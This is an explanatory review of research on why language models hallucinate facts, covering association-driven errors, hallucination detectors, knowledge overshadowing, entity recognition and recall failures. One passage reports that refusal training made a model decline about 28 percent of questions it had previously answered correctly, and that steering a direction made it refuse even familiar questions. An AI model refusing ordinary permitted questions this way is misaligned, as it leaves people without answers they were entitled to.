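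A shortage of space doesn't explain the geometry, because the small models could memorise the same links as a lookup when their vectors were frozen. The lookup was also easier to learn, taking two training steps on one small network, while the geometry took about 100. A model might therefore develop shared structure for reasons other than the saving calculated earlier. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to how a simpler two-layer model tends to train, but don't have a full explanation for transformers. They suggest that this kind of storage could make single facts harder to edit and lead models to hallucinate associations. Their evidence comes from artificial networks, where the links have no wording and every item is a single token.

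Training settings also affect whether a model uses the structure in its data. Basareh and colleagues included facts that follow from one another, such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling". When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, a model needed to be just as wide for these facts as for random ones. When they also tuned settings such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, a narrower model was enough.

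The same kind of penalty can determine whether a model remembers exceptions to a rule. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed simple classifiers trained on a mixture of examples that follow a rule and examples with random labels. For many of these classifiers, the penalty that best helped them learn the rule also made them forget some of the random labels. On an image task, deeper networks that learned their own representations largely avoided this trade-off. If language models behave similarly, two models of the same size could learn the same associations from the same text but differ in how many exceptions they remember.

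## Wrong answers that come from true associations

A model that can't store every exception will sometimes give the answer its associations favour. Errors can show this more clearly than correct answers. If the model gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago", it has probably used something it learned about him, but not the fact the prompt asked for. If it answers "Portland" for a person who barely appears in its training data, the mistake is different, because the model had learned almost nothing about that person.

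Cheang and colleagues tested whether these two kinds of error also differ inside the model. They used 12,293 prompts to ask LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They left out places, like the cities in the Obama example, because a model may correctly name a state where the database lists a city. They also left out citizenship, because a model can often guess it from a name.

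### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

For each false answer, the researchers ran the prompt again with attention knockout, so that later tokens couldn't draw on the subject's name. They then measured how much the model's predictions had changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the distribution over possible next tokens in the ordinary run, Q is the distribution with the subject blocked, and H is entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose that a model has only two candidate names for somebody's father:

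| Kind of error | Probability of its answer | With the subject blocked | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Unassociated | 30% | 20% | 0.01 |

These numbers are made up. In the study, a false answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for the model's correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
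|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this measure, 16 percent of LLaMA's errors were associated with the subject. The real share may be higher, because the threshold is the average for correct answers, which is strict. Some correct answers must fall below that average, and false answers that depend on the subject just as much as those do count as unassociated.

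The test also can't show whether the model used facts about the subject or only cues in the subject's name. A Swedish-sounding name could make Swedish names more likely for the person's father, and blocking the subject would remove that cue too. Some of the associated errors may therefore come from name heuristics.

### Nearly the same route as a correct answer

Cheang and colleagues then intervened on each of the three steps that Geva and colleagues had described. They corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the final token to the subject, and corrupted the hidden states at the final token. The interventions affected correct answers and associated errors to a similar degree and in much the same layers, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

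The attention result is circular, since the researchers had already used attention to sort the errors. They acknowledge this and offer the other two interventions as independent checks. But the intervention on the subject's hidden states isn't very independent. Only attention can carry information from the subject to later tokens, so if blocking that attention hardly changes an answer, corrupting the subject's states can't change the answer much either. The intervention at the final token is a better check, because corrupting that state could change any answer, whatever it depends on.

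The researchers made other measurements without intervening on the model. In LLaMA's middle layers, the subject's hidden states were about the same size for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors. They also compared the final token's hidden states across prompts. By layer 25, the average similarity between these states (on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way) had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, presumably because the model had added little about each person to what the prompts had in common.

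These measurements still compare groups from the original sorting, so they would be more convincing with errors identified in another way. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such errors by training small models on profiles of invented people. A person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, methods for detecting false answers became much less accurate, and models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

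These errors come from name heuristics. Wang and colleagues studied errors closer to subject association in existing models. They asked GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B factual questions and measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the question's entities and those that mention the answer's. The greater the overlap, the worse the detectors were at telling false answers from correct ones. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance.

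### What detectors and refusal training pick up

A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be false. Researchers usually report the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

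Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on LLaMA, separately for each kind of error:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

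Sampling five answers to each prompt and checking whether they agreed gave a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is using what it has learned, not whether its answer is true.

The result for answer probability is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The divergence tends to be large when blocking the subject turns a confident prediction into a vague one, so sorting by divergence probably selected confident errors. The hidden states also contain some information about truth, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the best detector of associated errors was 0.66 to 0.72, clearly above chance.

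A detector may also find more information in the answer itself. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on hidden states at the answer's tokens in 12 models. Blocking attention from the key words of the question changed the detector's prediction for some answers. For others, the prediction stayed much the same even when the researchers removed the question entirely. The first group had more popular subjects and more correct answers, so the detector seems to rely more on the answer alone when the subject is obscure. The researchers didn't separate associated from unassociated errors, so it isn't clear whether using the answer's hidden states would help detect the associated ones.

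Refusal training had the same problem as detection. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5 percent it refused among those it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 percent of new prompts of that kind.

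### More common for popular people

The researchers also divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows LLaMA's results for the lowest and highest groups, in percent.

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Highest | 52 | 14 | 34 |

The model made far fewer errors about popular people, but about 29 percent of those errors were associated, compared with 1 percent in the least popular group. We would expect this if a model must learn something about a person before it can make this kind of mistake. Even for the most popular people, though, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

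Most correct answers and associated errors presumably draw on what the model has learned about the person. Of these two kinds of answer combined, about a sixth were false in the least popular group and about a fifth in the most popular, though the first figure is very rough because it rests on a rounded 1 percent. There is no sign that such answers become more reliable as people become more popular, which also helps explain why popularity was useless for detecting associated errors.

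### When a common fact suppresses a rarer one

An error that comes from a true association doesn't show whether the model had also learned the correct fact. A model that answers "Chicago" may never have learned where Obama was born, or it may have learned that he was born in Honolulu and still answered "Chicago". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied how the second case could arise. They use "overshadowing" for cases where knowledge that was common in training suppresses related knowledge that was rarer. In their main example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, an answer that is strongly associated with North Korea but neglects the word "singer".

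They describe overshadowing with pairs of statements that share most of their words but have different answers. For Obama, the shared words might be his name and "in the city of", while "taught law" or "was born" determines the answer. If the law-teaching statement were much more common in training, the model might answer "Chicago" to both. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

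R = (how often the rarer prompt gets the common answer) / (how often the common prompt gets it)

If a model gave "Chicago" to 90 percent of the prompts about teaching law and to 45 percent of those about birth, R would be 0.5.

To see what determines R, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. The common statements outnumbered the rare ones by a ratio P, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. The results followed a logarithmic law:

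R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying the ratio by five always adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a model's rate of wrong answers can't exceed 100 percent.

R rose in the same way with two other quantities. One was the ratio of the whole prompt's length to the length of the words that determine the answer. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", this ratio is 7, because only one of the seven words, "singer", determines the answer. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0 percent chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50 percent when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

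The other quantity was the model's size. This is compatible with the evidence that larger models recall more facts, because a larger model can store more facts overall and still give the common answer more often when two similar statements compete. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn into general patterns more effectively, and lose some rarer statements as a result.

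They then used the law to predict how often models would make such errors after fine-tuning on ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0 percent of the actual rate on average, or 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50 percent. They controlled the frequencies in that training too. They can't precisely count how often a fact appears in ordinary pretraining text, where it can take many forms, so the law can't yet predict errors about Obama.

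Overshadowed knowledge is often still available. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt a second time with the neglected words masked, then scored possible answers by

log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | masked prompt)

When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The model is likely to give his name with or without the word "African", so the subtraction lowers his score relative to researchers whom the word makes more likely. On two tests of overshadowing, the method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 41.4 to 65.0 percent on one and from 20.8 to 46.8 percent on the other. It involved no further training, so the model must already have had the information needed to correct many of its wrong answers.

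### Competing associations in the same question

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined such competition more directly. One of their questions was whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. Both recorded for the label, but only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with Warner Bros.

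The researchers tested the effect of frequency by training three existing models further on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts, and the researchers varied how much more often one of those facts appeared with one person than with the other. They measured how far this shifted the models' choice between the two people.

| Model | No added imbalance | Greatest imbalance |
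|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

Higher numbers mean the model more strongly preferred the person who had appeared with the fact more often. The fact was true of both people, so it shouldn't have favoured either. All three models shifted in the expected direction, though Ministral-3 was about ten times as sensitive as Llama-3.2.

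On questions about real scientists, Tong and colleagues found that associations of this kind were about as strong behind correct answers as behind false ones, so they aren't a fault in themselves. But clues in the same question favoured opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19.3 percent of pairs of clues) than when it was right (13.7 percent).

This suggested a way to detect the errors. When a misleading association caused a false answer, removing the phrase that triggers it should lead the model to the correct answer, whereas removing the most important clue for a correct answer should mostly leave the model unsure. Tong and colleagues trained a detector on how the model's preferences changed after such removals. They tested it on scientist questions for which they had separately checked that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the relevant facts. The detector's AUROC was 0.910. Detectors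 based on uncertainty or hidden states scored 0.52 to 0.73, similar to the range Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors.

The detector had an easier task than most because each question came with two candidate answers, one of them correct. It also has to run the model many times per question. Even so, the gap suggests that researchers can learn more about such an error by changing the question than by examining a single run.

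### Recognising a subject without knowing the fact

A model could avoid many errors by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Part of this ability seems to depend on recognising the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied it in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active directions taken from a much larger set. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each direction:

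separation = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

Some directions responded almost exclusively to known subjects of all four types, and others to unknown ones. For example, a direction for known subjects responded to "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown subjects responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These directions indicate only whether a subject is familiar, whereas an entity cell responds to one particular subject.

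These directions also affect a model's behavior. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question about unfamiliar subjects and even decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction also made the heads that normally extract a subject's attributes attend less to the subject, so recognition seems to influence recall as well as refusal.

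But a model can recognise a subject without knowing the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues count a player as known if the model gets his birthplace and birth date right, even if it is wrong about everything else. The subject also comes before the relation in the prompts they used to find the directions, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", so the signal at the end of the subject can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for. They measured a separate direction after the whole question, and it distinguished correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.732.

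*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that promote refusal are active by default in this model, and components that respond to familiar subjects suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the components that respond to familiar subjects, and when the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, the model refused instead.

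Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of that work, explains that such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy's case is a little different, because the model evidently associated him with deep learning and chose a paper from that field. The explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers had to change the components much more than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" components wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

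Current models recognise most public figures but recall some attributes more accurately than others. In Wang and Song's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the correct age bracket for 97.1 percent of the figures it recognised and the correct country of residence for 87.2 percent. Some of the apparent errors may be due to people having moved or to outdated Wikidata entries. Models can also report recognising people who don't exist, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did for 14 to 20 percent of the invented people in the test.

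## Breadth of the subject and the point where recall fails

The more text a model has been trained on about a person, the more facts it can recall about them, but also the more true facts it can give that don't answer the question. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, models gave more correct answers about popular people than about obscure ones, but also made more of these associated errors. Obama is mentioned more often than an obscure person, and text about him also covers far more topics. This breadth might itself affect recall.

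### Breadth and what usually comes with it

Three other properties are easy to confuse with domain breadth:

| Property | Example | How it could cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Domain breadth | Text about Arnold Schwarzenegger covers bodybuilding, film and politics, while text about Usain Bolt is mostly about sprinting | More attributes compete to be the answer |
| Popularity | Bolt appears in far more text than a sprinter who never reached a major final | The model has few chances to learn facts about the lesser-known sprinter |
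| Number of similar entities | About thirty US states have a Washington County | The model gives a fact about the wrong county |
| Specificity of the relation | Obama's country of birth is easier to guess than the city, and the city is easier than the hospital | More answers are possible |

A subject's fame and breadth usually rise together, because a famous person tends to appear in text on more topics. How specific a question is may also affect how a model processes it, since models needed fewer layers to produce a place's continent than a company's headquarters.

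*A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring breadth. The researchers counted each entity's links in five knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by facts. They then turned every fact into a statement, asked five models whether it was true, and scored each entity by the share of its facts that the model accepted. Entities with more links scored higher.

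Entities with more links probably also appear in more text, as the researchers point out, so this result doesn't show that breadth itself helps recall. The relationship was much weaker in a graph drawn only from Wikipedia, whose entities are mostly well covered in training data. In addition, the statements came from the graphs, so nearly all of them should have been true, and a model that accepts any plausible statement about a familiar subject would score well without recalling anything.

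An entity's score also resembled the scores of the entities it was linked to. *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and checks it against randomly chosen entities with matching numbers of links. A model's knowledge of a subject therefore seems to depend partly on how well it knows the surrounding field, which is another confound for any study of breadth.

### Four places where recall can fail

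A model can give a wrong answer for at least four reasons:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The fact was never encoded | The model has read about a local politician, but never where she was born |
| The model doesn't recognise the subject | It doesn't know that Jack Back is the DJ David Guetta |
| It selects the wrong attribute | It gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace |
| The fact is encoded but the model can't recall it | It can complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club where they first played, but can't say which band first played there |

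These failures can overlap. A model that answers "Chicago" may also have encoded "Honolulu", and the third failure is then a special case of the fourth in which the competing answer is known.

There is direct evidence for the second and third. For the second, Ferrando and colleagues tested their directions for known and unknown subjects on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles, and the "known" ones less often. For the third, Chughtai and colleagues give an example of other attributes competing closely. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the top prediction was "football", but "quarterback" came fifth and his former wife, Gisele Bündchen, was also in the top 40.

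The first and fourth failures are harder to tell apart. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the model gets an equivalent question from errors that persist, but an error could persist either because the model lacks the fact or because it can't retrieve it.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate encoding from recall. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The encoding test gave a model the article's text up to where the answer appeared, about 100 words on average, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question in its place. The recall test asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the object, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk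 club.

A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight samples, were correct. The two definitions were then:

encoded = the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks

known = the model passes all four questions

By these definitions, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer immediately, and 11 to 12 percent when they could first reason in writing ("thinking"). Smaller models failed to encode facts more often. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion.

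Part of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tasks for 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of facts, but all four for only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent. These figures are close to the real results, even though the hypothetical model does equally well on both kinds of task. Real tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so the effect must be smaller, but the study probably still overstates how much encoded knowledge models can't recall.

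The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. The gap in immediate recall was much larger, at 84.6 percent of encoded facts for the most visited pages and 63.3 percent for the least visited. In the simple calculation, raising the chance of passing each task from 90 to 95 percent would raise encoding by less than one point and recall by about 16. A small difference in how well a model has learned two facts can therefore produce a large difference in recall.

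Reversed questions provide a fairer comparison, because each direction had two questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but couldn't always produce the answer. However, a model that merely associates Oasis with the Boardwalk club could also pick Oasis from a list, so this result is better evidence that the models associate the two names in both directions than that they know the specific fact connecting them.

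Thinking helped most where immediate recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones. In models designed to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, compared with 5 to 20 percent of those they hadn't encoded. Answers to repeated questions also became more consistent, so the gains didn't come simply from more varied guesses.

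*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found a similar benefit. Even when a model could make many attempts at a question, reasoning increased the chance that at least one was correct. Calderon and colleagues cite that work as suggesting that writing lets the model do more computation, and that the facts it writes first can prime the one it needs. If so, having many related facts about a subject may help a model recall a particular fact, even though those facts may also compete with it.

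The encoding test doesn't show what kind of link the model has stored. A passage about Obama's career at a law school would make "Chicago" a likely answer through association alone. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing answers that weren't easy to guess, but they relied on a model to identify those answers.

### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a formula that predicts recall from a model's size and how common a topic is. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They gave each model a quality score between 0 and 1 for each topic, based on whether the references existed, had the right details and were relevant. They estimated how often a topic appears in training text by counting the works about it in OpenAlex, a database of research.

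For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the rarest and the most common topic, the formula predicts these scores:

| Parameters | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) | Climate change (1.2 million works) |
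|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A tenfold increase in parameters raises the score as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. Model size alone explained 42 percent of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explained another 18 percent. Differences in training account for part of the remaining 40 percent, since the scores of two models of the same size could differ by up to 0.23.

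Larger models also recalled works that were less well known. The median reference that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Very small models seemed to give default answers that depended little on the topic. For example, Qwen3-8B used the surname Smith for an author in all 24 topics.

Even the largest models did worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although the rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are far outside the range of the data.

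The formula can't separate popularity from breadth. A topic with more works has more text about it but also more distinct facts to learn, as the researchers acknowledge. The task is also easier for broad topics, because a model can choose any ten of more than a million works on climate change but must find ten of only 32 on rural school dropout. If the model had to give the details of one particular work, a broad topic might be no easier, or even harder.

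Counts of individual facts give clearer evidence of how frequency affects recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted how often facts appeared in a model's training text. Recall rose with frequency in each language and was nearly perfect for facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in Russian.

### Differences between fields

Recall also differs between fields. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Recall counted as complete only if a model gave both accounts. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both for 52.4 percent of the questions, gave one for 45.3 percent, and failed on 2.4 percent.

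The table shows complete recall in five fields, averaged over all the models.

| Field | Complete recall (%) |
|---|---|
| People, organisations and events | 38.7 |
| Digital content and entertainment | 32.1 |
| News and public information | 22.7 |
| Government and civic affairs | 12.0 |
| Consumer products and services | 6.2 |

In the two weakest fields, the models still gave one of the two accounts for 55.6 and 62.1 percent of the questions, so they had usually learned something relevant, but not both versions. Pan and colleagues suggest that these fields are weaker because developers train models repeatedly on Wikipedia, which covers prominent people and events better than product prices or vote counts. Prices and vote counts are also more specific than many facts about people, so exposure during training may not be the whole explanation.

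The researchers also counted how many documents in a web collection supported each account. Complete failures were less frequent when more documents supported the more common account, and complete recall was more frequent when more documents supported the rarer one. This fits the idea that a common answer can keep a model from recalling a rarer one. But some omissions may be judgements rather than failures of recall, since a model that reasoned first sometimes treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

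### The fan effect

Psychologists have studied a similar competition since 1974, when John Anderson had people learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park". People took longer to recognise a sentence if they had also learned that the lawyer was in other places. The number of facts learned about a person or place is called its fan, and the slowing is called the fan effect.

ACT-R, a theory of human memory, explains it with two formulas:

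activation of a fact = B + Σ W × (strength of each cue)

strength of a cue = S − ln(fan)

B is the fact's base level, which rises with practice, W is the attention given to each cue, and S is the maximum strength of a cue. If the lawyer appears in one fact, ln 1 = 0 and the cue keeps its full strength. If he appears in ten, its strength falls by ln 10, or about 2.3. Popularity and breadth therefore have different effects in this theory, since repeating one fact raises B and adding other facts about the lawyer weakens the cue.

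Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, ran the first test of the fan effect on language models. They listed 26 pairs of people and places in a prompt and asked whether a given pair was present. When a pair was absent, Mistral and SOLAR were less certain of its absence if the person appeared in more of the listed pairs. The researchers found no significant effect for pairs that were present and acknowledge that the effect may be weak.

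*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports a larger test that used pairs of invented objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 read the pairs, then had to accept the ones it had seen and reject new combinations.

| Fan | Real pairs accepted (%) | False pairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 52.5 |

The model still recognized the real pairs but became more likely to accept false combinations of familiar parts, just as a model might accept that Obama was born in Chicago because its training text mentions both so often. This also gives reason to doubt scores based only on true statements, like those of Sahu and colleagues.

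The result at the highest fan calls for some caution, because pairing each of the 20 objects with all 20 locations uses up all 400 combinations, and it isn't clear how the researchers made new ones. They report that false acceptances began to rise at a fan of 3, where many combinations remain unused.

Both studies put the pairs in the prompt, where attention can look them up directly, so neither shows that learning more facts about a subject in training makes each fact harder to recall.

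### Adding attributes in a limited space

A simple calculation shows how breadth could interfere with facts learned in training. Suppose that a subject's hidden state is the sum of *k* attributes, each a random vector of length 1 in *d* dimensions:

h = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k

To check for an attribute, the model takes the dot product of its vector with h. For the first attribute, this gives

v₁ · h = 1 + (v₁ · v₂ + … + v₁ · v_k)

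The 1 is the signal and the rest is noise. Each overlap between two random vectors averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. There are k − 1 of them, so the typical size of the noise is √((k − 1)/d). For d = 1,000:

| Attributes | Noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | √(9/1,000) ≈ 0.09 |
| 100 | √(99/1,000) ≈ 0.31 |

With ten attributes, the signal is about ten times the noise, and an attribute the subject doesn't have will almost never score higher than one it has. With 100, a given wrong attribute scores higher than a right one about 1 percent of the time, so if the model had to choose among 800 cities, around ten wrong ones would outscore the right one on average.

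Breadth could cause random wrong answers from noise when a subject has too many attributes of any type, and true but irrelevant answers when it has several of the same type. For example, Honolulu and Chicago are both in Obama's sum, so both score about 1, however wide the model is.

Real models have more dimensions than this. With 4,096, the noise from 100 attributes falls to 0.16, and training can arrange the vectors to overlap less than random ones. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed in small transformers that the width a model needs grows with the number of relations per subject. But every subject in a given model had the same number of relations, so they didn't compare broad subjects with narrow ones.

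Pretrained models show some evidence of interference. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measured how much a model's representation of a topic in English overlaps with its representation of another language. Topics with more overlap tended to have lower recall in that language, though the strength of the relationship varied. This interference is between a topic and a language, not among facts about one subject.

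### Recognition or selection

These results suggest that models may fail on narrow, rare subjects because they don't recognise them, and on broad, familiar ones because they select the wrong attribute. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. It classifies errors by what the MLP layers add at the last subject token. An error is an enrichment failure if the correct answer never ranks in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary there, and an extraction failure if it does.

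| | Llama 2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 49.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Enrichment failures (% of errors) | 22.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Extraction failures (% of errors) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 32.7 |

As expected, the subject had stronger associations in extraction failures than in enrichment failures, both with the correct answer (1.17 against 0.47) and with the wrong one (1.69 against 0.81). Adding random noise to the subject made the model prefer the correct answer in 55 percent of attempts for extraction failures, but only 14 percent for enrichment failures, which suggests that the correct answer was easier to recover in extraction failures.

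Something besides the subject must affect where recall fails. Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size, were trained on the same text and had similar accuracy, yet most of Pythia's errors were extraction failures and most of GPT-J's were enrichment failures. The wrong answer had the stronger association in both types of failure, so this pattern isn't limited to extraction failures.

Yu and colleagues measured association between individual words, not the breadth of a subject. An enrichment failure isn't quite the same as a failure to recognise the subject, because a model can recognise a person without having learned the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues test recognition, but they excluded subjects for which a model knew exactly one attribute, and these may be the most informative cases.

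Associated errors rise with a subject's popularity, which supports the half of the hypothesis about familiar subjects. The results of Calderon and colleagues complicate the half about rare subjects, because frontier models had encoded most of the rare facts. However, their encoding test supplied a passage about the subject, which may have helped the models recognise it. A model that succeeds only with the passage could still have a problem recognising the subject.

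### An experiment that would vary breadth alone

No published study appears to have varied breadth while holding frequency fixed in a full-size model, but existing methods could be adapted to do this. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled how often models saw each fact about invented people, and *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) did the same with biographies inserted into ordinary web text. Both gave every person six attributes, and a test of breadth would vary that number.

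The difficulty is that adding facts changes frequency too. If each fact appears 100 times, a person with 20 facts appears more often than one with five. Neutral sentences that mention the name but teach nothing stable about the person could make up the difference:

| Group | Facts | Cities among them | Mentions in facts | Neutral mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, one city | 5 | 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
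| Narrow, four cities | 5 | 4 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Broad, one city | 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Broad, four cities | 20 | 4 | 2,000 | 0 |

Each person would appear 2,000 times and each birthplace 100 times. Researchers would draw the names and cities at random, so that no group had names that were easier to guess. They would train one model on all four groups, so that the groups shared its capacity. They would also make sure, as Zucchet and colleagues did, that no fact could be inferred from another.

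They would then ask for birthplaces. If a large number of attributes is enough to cause interference, recall should be worse for the broad groups, and the wrong answers should often be cities with no link to the person. If the difficulty is choosing among several linked cities, recall should be worse for the groups with four cities, whatever their breadth, and the wrong answers should be the person's other cities. If having many associated facts helps recall, it should be better for the broad group with one city than for the narrow group with one city.

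Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the mentions would test the hypothesis about rare subjects. The hypothesis predicts that errors about narrow, rarely mentioned people will come with a weak recognition signal at the last subject token, and that a sentence identifying the person will correct many of them. The same sentence should correct far fewer errors about a familiar person linked to four cities, because the model already recognizes that person.
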